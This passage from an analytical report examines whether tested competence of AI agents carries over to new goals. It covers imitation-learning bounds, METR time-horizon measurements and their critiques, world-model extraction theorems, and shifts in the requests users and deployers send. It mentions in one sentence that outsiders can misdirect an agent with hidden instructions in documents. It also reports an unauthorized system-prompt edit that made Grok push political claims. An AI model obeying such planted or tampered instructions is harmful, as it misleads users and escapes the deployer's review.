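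The result requires the expert's policy to be in the class. It also requires a ceiling on the total cost of a run that does not rise with the run's length, as when a task either succeeds or fails. If every step can cost up to 1, the loss grows in proportion to L, not L². The agent must also use what it learns at one step in the others. If it needed a separate rule for each of 100 steps, with a million candidates for each, ln N would be 100 times as large and the formula would give a limit of 138%, which rules nothing out. If the expert's decisions vary, the loss generally falls more slowly as demonstrations are added.

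Counting whole runs matters in related problems too. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies agents that may halt when their demonstrations give no guidance. Its first analysis treats each step separately and requires a number of demonstrations that grows with L², even when costs have a fixed ceiling. Analyzing whole runs instead removes the L² factor.

### Goals longer than any demonstration

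Ross and Bagnell's formula doesn't allow measuring ε on 10-step tasks and then setting L to 100, because ε is an average over all the steps of the expert's runs, and 10-step demonstrations contain no examples of steps 11 to 100. Foster and colleagues' formula doesn't contain L, but its n demonstrations must still be runs of the kind the agent will face.

Research on imitation across several tasks comes closer to the problem. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems*, study controllers for systems that obey linear equations. The learner finds a compact description of the system's state that is useful in many old tasks, then learns a new task with that description. Its error on the new task is at most roughly

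(k × state dimension) / (data from old tasks) + (k × control dimension) / (data from the new task)

where k is the size of the compact description. Data from old tasks shrink the first term, but only demonstrations of the new task shrink the second.

| Result | Limit on the loss | What it assumes about the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | L²ε | Same mix and same length as in the demonstrations |
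| DAgger | About uLε | Same mix and same length as in the runs that the expert corrected |
| Foster and colleagues | Proportional to ln(N/δ)/n, with a fixed ceiling on total cost | Same mix and same length as in the demonstrations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Falls with data from old and new tasks | Demonstrations of the new task exist, the old tasks are related to it, and all runs have the same length |

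None of these results covers a change to goals longer than those demonstrated. A developer can extend a guarantee only when the long goal is a series of familiar ones. If a customer asks for five refunds in one message, and the agent fails on 1% of single refunds, the chance that at least one of the five fails is at most 5%. This bound holds only if each task starts from a situation like those in the demonstrations. That is plausible for refunds on five separate orders, but much less plausible for five successive changes to one contract, because each change starts from the document as the agent left it.

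### How success falls with length in current agents

The best-known measurements of success against task length come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation measures length by the time a human expert needs, not by how long the agent works or how many steps it takes. It pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a human time t:

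ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

An agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which this curve crosses 50% and 80%.

METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

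Agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks much shorter than those they complete half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the 80% horizon at between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon across a range of models. It cites METR's May 2026 risk report, which estimated that the best public models of February and March had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (range 5 to 61) and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half (range 50 to 160 minutes).

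Those two figures make it possible to check whether independent errors explain the decline. The table compares two curves with the same 50% horizon. The first has the form METR uses and passes through both points. The second describes an agent with a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human.

| Human time for the task | Success on METR's type of curve | Success with a constant error rate |
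|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 95% | 99% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% | 92% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 39% | 25% |

The agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant error rate predicts, and their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. One reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Errors may still accumulate within a task, but length alone doesn't reliably predict which tasks an agent will fail.

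The table also shows how demanding a 5% limit on failures is. As a rough extrapolation, an agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would meet the limit only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Other kinds of work, and the dispute over the tasks

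METR's main suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In other domains, METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR assessed their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

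The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Critics have questioned both the sample of tasks and the human completion times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timings and relied on an expert's estimate. They also found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5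 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 9-minute figure above falls in this 2-to-30-minute range, which is another reason to treat it with caution.

Human timings are least reliable for long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had human timings for only 5 of the suite's 31 long tasks. In a March research note, METR (2026) reported that results were becoming more sensitive to how they were analysed as models solved more of the suite. Correcting one modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Automatic scoring is also less reliable on long tasks. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

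The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This uncertainty matters more for a competence guarantee, which depends on the horizon for a particular kind of work, than for a forecast, which depends mainly on the growth rate.

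The time horizon may be far shorter on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside the companies with METR-style horizons for the same models. Other analysts had estimated those horizons from Epoch AI's capabilities index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. From Naam's numbers, OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own work works out to about 12 minutes. Some of the gap may come from the index, or from real tasks that nobody could have completed.

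METR concedes much of the criticism about its sample. It says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that a horizon of 8 hours doesn't mean an agent can do 8 hours of an experienced employee's job. The people it times are new to each task, like a recent hire or a freelancer, and probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. An employee who amends the same company's contracts every week might take 20 minutes to make a change that would take a newcomer two hours. A deployer who looked up 20 minutes on METR's curve would then overestimate the agent's chance of success.

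## Does competence on tested goals show knowledge that carries over?

A developer can test an agent on only a small share of the goals that users might set. One argument gives reason to hope that its competence extends to the rest. An agent that succeeds at enough multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, and that knowledge is useful for other goals in the same environment, so the agent should be competent at those too.

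Several theorems support the first step of this argument. The second step is less secure, because an agent may have knowledge without using it, or use knowledge that is too inaccurate for the new goal.

### Reading an agent's knowledge from its choices

Richens and colleagues prove the first step for a simple kind of environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state, and a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. The proof is a procedure for extracting these estimates from an agent by giving it goals and watching its first action.

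Suppose that customers sign 60% of the contract amendments that the office agent sends them, and the developer wants to know whether the agent has learned this. The developer gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- write "few" in the log, then send 50 amendments, of which at most k come back signed
- write "many" in the log, then send 50 amendments, of which more than k come back signed

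The log entry commits the agent to one of the two, and the agent can't influence the signatures afterwards, so a competent agent writes whichever entry is more likely to come true. The developer repeats the question with increasing values of k until the answer changes from "many" to "few". For the best possible agent, this happens at k = 30, because the chance of at most 29 signatures is 44% and the chance of at most 30 is 55%. Dividing 30 by 50 gives the right probability, 60%.

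A less competent agent might change its answer too early or too late, but only by a limited amount, since a wrong entry far from the true value would cost it most of its chance of success. If the agent's regret, as a ratio, is at most δ on every goal up to depth n, then the error in the estimate of a transition probability p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each amendment adds two sub-goals (sending it and getting the required response) and the log entry adds one more, so a goal with 50 amendments has depth 101. With δ = 0.1 and p = 50%, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points, and it is often smaller. In the 60% example, a wrong entry at k = 29 or k = 30 would reduce the agent's chance of success by about a fifth, so an agent with δ = 0.1 has to answer every question correctly.

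A weaker agent can satisfy the same 7.5-point limit if its competence extends to deeper goals. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best achievable chance of success (δ = 0.9) satisfies the limit if it does so on goals with 450 amendments.

But the agent doesn't have to know much about rare events. With 50 attempts, the best agent writes "few" at every k if the event's probability is below about 1.4%. These questions therefore cannot show whether the agent distinguishes an event that never happens from one that happens once in 100 attempts, such as an amendment accidentally cancelling the customer's existing contract.

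The tested goals must also take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at every goal it must achieve with its next action, we still can't infer any limits on the transition probabilities from its choices. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best. If emails get more signatures than phone calls, it sends an email, whether emails work 20% or 80% of the time.

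### Agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment

The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows environments that the agent can't fully see. This more general result has a stricter requirement, δ < ½, and a looser limit on the error, which rises from 7.5 points to about 12 in the case above. An agent that tossed a coin for each log entry would always have at least half the best achievable chance of success, so competence at that level is no evidence of knowledge.

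Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. Each goal offers a choice between just two sequences, such as a run of signed amendments and a run of unsigned ones, rather than among every order in which 50 customers could sign or refuse.

The proof for partly hidden environments also shows how little competence these goals can require. They have no deadline, so an agent only has to think about its first action and can then move at random until the right situation comes up. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. An office agent that acted at random until an amendment happened to go out would not be competent in any sense that matters to a company.

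### When the agent fails some of the goals

Real agents rarely come close to the best achievable chance of success on every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested their procedure on agents that break this condition. They trained the agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, with a regret of 100%, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from agents whose average regret was low. For goals of depth 100, the average error was 15.6 points after 500 training steps and 3.2 points after 10,000.

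The agents in this experiment planned with an explicit world model, although the procedure took only their choices as input. The results are therefore evidence that the procedure works, but not that agents without an explicit model acquire an implicit one.

An agent can have accurate knowledge and still fail almost completely. Suppose an event succeeds with a probability of 48.5%, but the agent believes the probability is 51.5%. If the agent has to choose between 100 successes in a row and 100 failures in a row, it chooses the successes, which are only 0.25% as likely as the failures. Its regret is 99.75% when measured as a ratio, because the 3-point error compounds over 100 events. The regret is practically zero when measured as a difference, since even the more likely run would occur less than once in 10²⁸ attempts.

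Khetarpal and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for agents that exceed a regret limit ζ on a share δ of goals. It covers only actions that reliably have their intended effect in the situation at hand, which they call affordances. The procedure asks the same either-or questions and picks the estimate that best fits all the answers. For any margin ε above zero, and δ below ½,

probability that the error is at least φ + ε ≤ ρⁿᵉ / (1 − ρ), with e = ε in the exponent,

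where φ = ½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)).

In the theorem, n is labelled the depth, but in the proof it is the number of attempts. With n = 100, a regret limit of 0.1 and a margin of 0.05, φ is 5.5 points, so the theorem limits the probability of an error of at least 10.5 points.

| Share of goals over the regret limit | Limit on the probability of an error of 10.5 points or more |
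|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% |
| 11% | 26% |
| 30% | None, because the formula gives more than 1 |

A goal with 100 attempts has depth 201. With 50 attempts, the goal is about half as deep, the figure for a 5% share rises from 2.8% to 22%, and that figure applies to errors of 12.8 points or more.

Khetarpal and colleagues assume that exceeding the regret limit on one goal is independent of exceeding it on another. This is plausible for random slips but not for errors caused by a mistaken belief. Suppose the office agent believes that 72% of customers sign, when the true figure is 60%. In questions about 100 amendments, it writes "many" for every k up to 71. For k from 61 to 71, this lowers its chance of success by more than 10 points, so it exceeds the limit on 11 of the 100 questions. If these failures were independent, the probability that the estimate is off by 10.5 points or more would be at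 most 26%. But they all come from the same mistaken belief, and the estimate is certain to be about 12 points too high.

Nayebi avoids the assumption by using average regret, and also allows agents to choose at random. The average covers all transitions and all values of k equally. If the average regret is r, then

average error ≤ t/√n + r/c + a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n

where n is again the number of attempts. The constants depend on a margin γ between 0 and ½, which one can choose freely: c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). The margin separates clear decisions from close ones. If γ is ¼, a decision is clear when the better option has a chance of at least 75%, and choosing the worse one then costs at least c, or two thirds, of the best achievable chance. Low average regret means that the agent rarely makes such mistakes.

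With this margin and an average regret of 3.2%, the first two terms add up to 22 points for 100 attempts and 6.5 points for 10,000. More attempts shrink the first term but not the second. Since c is always below 1, the limit on the average error is never lower than the average regret.

An agent could also be completely wrong about one transition in a hundred without raising the average error by more than one percentage point. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

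### Certifying knowledge one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that developers should stop looking for a guarantee over every goal. They prove that if an agent of a certain kind is not optimal, then for any regret limit below 100%, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which the agent's regret exceeds the limit. The proof constructs this goal by repeating one at which the agent falls short, with a return to the starting state each time. For example, if the office agent's chance of completing an address change is 98% of the best achievable, its chance of completing 35 in a row is less than half of the best achievable.

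The result covers agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal alone, without randomness or memory of earlier steps. An agent that can remember its first attempt might do better on the second. The proof also assumes that the agent pursues a goal in the same way whether that goal stands alone or is part of a longer one. The result is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to goals up to a maximum depth, but it shows why a guarantee up to that depth does not automatically extend to deeper goals.

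Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent's knowledge of each transition separately. The agent has to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts, for each r from 0 to n − 1. If its choices are consistent with a regret of at most δ, for a δ below ½, the error in the recovered probability is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

For 50 attempts, δ = 0.1 and p = 50%, this limit is 4.4 points, compared with 7.5 from the earlier theorem. But its second term does not shrink with more attempts, so beyond about 240 attempts the earlier limit is lower.

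To issue a certificate, the developer must know the true transition probability or have a good estimate of it from a simulator or records. For the office agent, the developer would first have to find out from the company's files that 60% of customers sign. The method therefore checks whether an agent knows something its developer also knows. It can't certify knowledge of situations for which nobody has data.

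Lu and colleagues demonstrated the method in a simulated maze with 625 positions. They placed a key and a door where the agent's knowledge had passed certification, and a pen and paper where it had not. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but on the way to the pen and paper it often got stuck in loops. This agent planned its route with its own model of the maze, so errors in the model were likely to cause errors in the route. The demonstration is weaker evidence about agents that may not plan this way.

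Without outside data, an agent's behaviour can mislead an observer about what it knows. Lu and colleagues show that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a world model in which the same behaviour looks competent. If the office agent keeps telephoning customers who never answer, for example, an observer who assumes it is competent might conclude that telephoning works. For goals of depth 10 that a perfect agent always achieves, a model that makes an agent with 40% regret look like one with 10% regret must get some transition probability wrong by at least about 1.6 percentage points.

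### From knowledge to success

The hope that competence will carry over combines three claims, and the theorems establish only one of them.

| Claim | What is known |
|---|---|
| One can extract information about the environment from the agent's choices | Proved for agents that are competent at the either-or goals, under the assumptions above |
| The agent uses this information when it pursues new goals | Not proved, and false for some agents that meet the conditions |
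| The agent succeeds at new goals | Not proved, except for goals that the original guarantee already covers |

An extreme example shows how the first claim can be true without the other two. An agent could answer every either-or question correctly, carry out the goal it has chosen, and do nothing when given any other goal. The proof by Richens and colleagues needs competence only at the either-or goals, so the developer could extract an accurate world model from this agent even though it would fail at everything else. Richens and colleagues say the theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The robots that reached for the usual object are a real case of agents not acting on information they have, since their internal activity identified the object in the instruction.

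Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe. Their small test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 attempts per goal, trying every value of k for each combination would take about 100,000 questions, while halving the range of possible values each time would take about 12,000. An office agent that reads free text can encounter far more states than anyone could list, and Richens and colleagues leave methods that work at a larger scale to future research.

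Even an agent that plans with its knowledge needs that knowledge to be accurate enough. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) assumes, without proof, that an agent with an accurate model of the immediate results of its actions can accurately judge the value of those actions for every goal. Lu and colleagues prove a related result for goals that succeed or fail within n steps. If the model's probabilities for the immediate results of every action are within a total variation distance Δ of the true ones, then for any way of acting, the model's predicted chance of success is off by at most nΔ.

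An agent that plans perfectly with its model chooses the plan with the highest chance of success according to that model. That estimate may be up to nΔ too high, and the estimate for the truly best plan up to nΔ too low, so the agent's chance of success can fall short of the best achievable by at most 2nΔ. If each action has only two possible results and the model is off by 7.5 percentage points, this limit exceeds 100%, and so guarantees nothing, for goals of seven steps or more.

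To keep the shortfall below 5 points on ten-step goals, the model would have to be accurate to within 0.25 points. Under the general bound by Richens and colleagues, an agent with δ = 0.1 would have to be competent at goals of depth almost 89,000 to guarantee this accuracy for a probability of 50%. Their sharper approximation for small δ and large n lowers the required depth, but it is still in the thousands. These are worst-case figures, and an agent may do much better in practice. But testing the ten-step goals directly would be a far easier way to obtain a guarantee.

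The calculation also assumes the environment stays the same. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a customer's delivery fee and tax rate always change together when the customer moves. The office agent can predict both without knowing whether one determines the other. If the company changes how it sets the fee, the agent may no longer predict the tax rate correctly.

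Agents may also have to recognize which environment they are in. Yamin and colleagues study agents that are not told this and have to infer it from experience. They prove that if two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, the memory of an agent that is nearly optimal in both must differ between them at that point. For example, the office agent may see the same screen for customers in two countries, only one of which requires signatures on paper. To be competent in both, it must remember earlier information that distinguishes them. Tests that involve only one country would not show whether it does.

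A world model also contains no information about what the company wants. An agent may know exactly how a late refund will affect the customer's account and still not know whether the company wants to pay it.

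## How users and deployers change the goals an agent receives

Users and deployers can change an agent's goals after it has been tested, even if the underlying model stays the same. Users can do this by making different requests. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, can do it by changing the agent's standing instructions, its tools or the channels through which requests arrive. These changes to the agent's goals are often unintentional.

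| Who acts | What they do | What moves | Why it can pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | New people start to use the agent | Frequencies | Total traffic grows, and nobody compares old users with new ones |
| Users | They hand over longer tasks and check less | Length | Habits change gradually, and most tasks stay short |
| Users or deployer | They send easy tasks elsewhere | Frequencies | The number of failures falls |
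| Deployer | Rewrites the standing instructions or a template | What counts as success | Users' messages look the same as before |
| Deployer | Adds a tool or a source of data | New kinds of goal | The company sees a new feature, not a new set of requests |
| Deployer | Puts the agent under a program that splits tasks into parts | Length and frequencies | Each part looks like an ordinary short task |
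| Deployer | Sells the agent for a new purpose | All of these | The agent and its test results stay the same |

Outsiders can also misdirect an agent on purpose, for example by hiding instructions in a document that it reads.

### Changes in who asks, and for what

The mix of requests can change within days. Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of studies of how people use its model Claude. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on April 15 and dropped sharply on April 16. For a developer who had drawn test tasks in May, the density ratio for tax questions would have been 8 on April 14 and 15, the same as for the office agent's contract amendments.

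Personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Even when conversations are sorted only into personal and other, the weekday and weekend distributions are almost 0.15 apart in total variation distance. If a developer collects test tasks only from Monday to Friday, the resulting guarantee does not cover weekend use.

A comparison of the two previous reports shows slower changes. For the January report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its consumer service, Claude.ai, between November 13 and 20, 2025. For the March report, Anthropic (2026) sampled another million between February 5 and 12, 2026. Between the two samples, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, while work stayed at about 46%. Anthropic attributes part of the change to students' winter holidays and part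 to casual users who signed up from February.

The total variation distance between these two mixes is 0.07, so if the failure rate within each category stayed the same, the overall rate could have risen by at most 7 percentage points. But the categories are very broad. Work on Claude.ai came to include less coding and more management, and the average task became slightly simpler.

New users can also change the failure rate on a familiar kind of task. In the February sample, conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often if the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The difference was still about 3 points when Anthropic compared only conversations about the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when it also adjusted for the model, country and type of use. Experienced users may have learned to ask better, or early users may have been more skilled from the start. Either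 way, a wave of newcomers could raise the failure rate on every kind of task even if the mix of tasks stayed the same.

Existing users change their requests too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenAI's consumer chatbot from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025 and classified a representative sample of conversations. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% of the total. More than two thirds of the growth in such messages came from people who already used ChatGPT, so a deployer who tracked only who was signing up would have missed most of it.

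### When easy work goes elsewhere

People also move work between products. Anthropic's March report describes coding tasks moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accounts for much of the traffic. OpenAI noted a similar shift in its figures for the first quarter of 2026, which exclude its own agent, Codex. In those figures, specialized tasks grew relative to general writing. Someone looking only at the consumer chatbots might conclude that people needed less technical help, when they were getting it from another product.

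A competence guarantee can fail when an agent stops receiving easy tasks. Suppose the company opens a self-service page that handles all address changes and 600 of every 700 refunds. Out of every 1,000 requests the office agent used to receive, it now receives 100 refunds and 50 contract amendments. It fails on 1 refund and 20 amendments, so its failure rate rises from 3.2% to 14%, even though no customer has asked for anything new. A manager who counts complaints would think the agent had improved, because the number of failures has fallen from 32 to 21.

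### What the usage studies measure about failure

To judge how a change in the mix of requests affects risk, a developer also needs the failure rate for each kind of request. In Anthropic's January report, requests for help with everyday personal tasks succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 61% for software development. If 10% of all conversations moved from personal tasks to software development, the overall failure rate would rise by 1.7 percentage points.

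Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Anthropic checked this classifier against human ratings on a small set of conversations and describes its measures as directionally accurate rather than exact. Such a classifier can also become less accurate when the work it judges changes, as the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index did. The large usage studies from Anthropic and OpenAI don't report audited failure rates by kind of goal. Developers can use these studies to see how fast a mix of requests can change, but they have to measure failure rates themselves.

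Users' choices also affect the success rates. Anthropic points out that people decide which tasks to bring to Claude, and that if they avoid tasks they expect to fail, the observed success rate is higher than it would be across all possible tasks. A better model may not raise the rate, because people may give it harder versions of the same tasks. The failure rate can therefore stay steady while the agent and its goals both change a lot, because the two changes cancel out.

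### Longer tasks and lighter supervision

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied how people use Codex, which OpenAI originally designed for software development. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold from the start of the year. OpenAI's summary of the research, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), reports that this share was 25.6% in May, and that 70.2% requested at least one task that would take more than one hour. A language model estimated the task times from a random sample of 0.1% of users, and OpenAI advises treating the estimates as directional rather than exact.

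These figures are shares of users, not requests, so it is hard to tell from them how much agents' goals have changed. Suppose 1% of all requests are longer than eight hours. A user who makes 3 requests in a month has a 3% chance of making at least one long request, and a user who makes 30 has a 26% chance. A tenfold rise in how often people use Codex could therefore produce nearly the whole increase, even if their mix of tasks stayed the same. The growth probably reflects both heavier use and longer tasks, but the published shares do not show how much each contributed.

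The kind of user changed as well. According to OpenAI, the number of individual users who are not developers rose 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. More than a quarter of what OpenAI employees in business roles produced with Codex was engineering or coding. Staff who take on work outside their field may find it harder to notice when the agent has done it badly.

Trust affects how closely people supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention but had moved from approving every action to stepping in when something looked wrong.

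The same study measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it stops. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so a developer who tracked only typical tasks would have seen no change. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that greater capability was not the only cause and that users may have been gaining trust. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled and because people returned from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

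The failure rate a deployer measures in use depends partly on supervision. Suppose clerks check 80% of the office agent's work and correct half of the failures in what they check. Customers then experience a failure rate of 1.9%, instead of the 3.2% they would experience without the checks. If the clerks come to trust the agent and check only 60% of its work, the rate rises to 2.2%, although neither the agent nor the requests have changed.

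Reduced supervision may lower success more on long tasks. In Anthropic's January data, success through the API fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. On Claude.ai, success fell far more slowly as tasks got longer. Anthropic's explanation is that people in a conversation break a task into smaller steps and correct Claude along the way, whereas each API record contains only a single exchange. API and Claude.ai users also bring different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections.

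Switching products can remove such corrections even if the task stays the same. In the June report, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in Anthropic's chat products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. If a company moved its writers from the chat products to Claude Code, they would ask for the same articles but lose most of their opportunities to correct the drafts.

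### New instructions for the same messages

An agent's goal usually consists of the user's message and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer places before every message. Editing the system prompt can change the goal of every request at once.

This happened to Grok, a chatbot that xAI develops and runs on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. The article quotes xAI's explanation that an unauthorized modification to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

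Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI acknowledged in the same statement that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. The company reversed the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised safeguards to prevent employees from updating the prompt without a review. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025), and Grok's system prompts have since become public on the software platform GitHub.

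Users were asking Grok the same sorts of questions as the day before, so comparing their messages would not have revealed the cause. People noticed within hours because Grok replies in public and the replies were strange. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. The update had been active for 16 hours, and xAI said it was independent of the underlying language model. Testing the model alone would not have revealed either change.

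Most edits to a prompt are authorized and much less conspicuous. Suppose the company adds a line to the office agent's refund template telling it to offer store credit before cash. An agent that pays cash immediately, as the clerks did in the demonstrations, now fails at a task it used to complete. If the people who check its work still use the old criteria, they will record that failure as a success. The company's dashboard would still show a 1% failure rate for refunds, but that rate would be measured against the old goal.

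### New tools, new purposes and split tasks

When an agent gains a new tool, users send it requests that were previously pointless. After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). In Brazil and Colombia, the share was more than 10%. The figures are for individual accounts and include finding and analysing media, which people could already do. For requests that only the new tool makes possible, the density ratio is infinite, as it was for the office agent's deletion requests.

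An agent can also stop receiving the original task and receive only parts of it. Suppose the company installs a coordinating program that splits each contract amendment into 10 parts, such as finding the current version or drafting one clause, and sends each part to the office agent as a separate request. If the agent fails on 5% of these parts, independently, and one failure spoils the amendment, it still fails on about 40% of amendments (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Customers see no difference, but the agent's logs now list 10 separate requests per amendment, with a failure rate of 5% per request.

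| | Counted by customer request | Counted by request to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| Share that concerns amendments | 5% | 34% |
| Failures | 32 | 37 |
| Failure rate | 3.2% | 2.6% |

The logged failure rate has fallen, but the agent serves customers no better. The apparent sevenfold rise in amendment work also comes from how the work is counted. Anthropic's March report mentions the same complication in real data. Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which Anthropic's system labels as distinct tasks, so the work appears spread across many categories.

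A deployer can see its own agents' tasks in full, but the company that supplies the model receives requests from many deployers and may be unable to piece them together into whole tasks. Anthropic says that it has no reliable way to link API requests into sessions, and that human reviewers may check an agent's work where Anthropic can't see it. It analysed 998,481 actions by its customers' agents and found that nearly half concerned software engineering. Because the sample counts actions, tasks with many steps carry more weight in it.

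Even the deployer may not look closely at what its agents do. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half their working week. Staff have built tools to monitor the agents in response, but these tools can reveal a new kind of request only if somebody has thought to record it.

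When a deployer sells an agent for a new purpose, its customers, documents, instructions and standards of success can all change at once. This would happen if an insurer licensed an office agent to handle claims. The deployer might still advertise the failure rates measured on office work, but those rates would not show how often the agent fails at handling claims.

### When a guarantee attracts new requests

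Publishing a guarantee can change the requests an agent receives. If the company announces that the office agent fails on only 3.2% of requests, the sales team may conclude that it's safe to send over the contract work. The 3.2% figure was accurate when the company announced it, but it no longer holds once the sales team acts on it and changes the mix of requests.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic on one road sends drivers to another. The paper examines what happens if a developer repeatedly retrains a model on the data that result from its last deployment. The equivalent for a guarantee is to repeatedly measure the failure rate and publish the new figure.

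Suppose that the sales team sends enough work to make amendments 40% of requests when the published rate is 3.2%, and that this share falls by 2 percentage points for each percentage point the published rate rises. The other requests keep their old proportions relative to one another.

| Published failure rate | Share of amendments that results | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 40% | 16.8% |
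| 16.8% | 12.8% | 6.2% |
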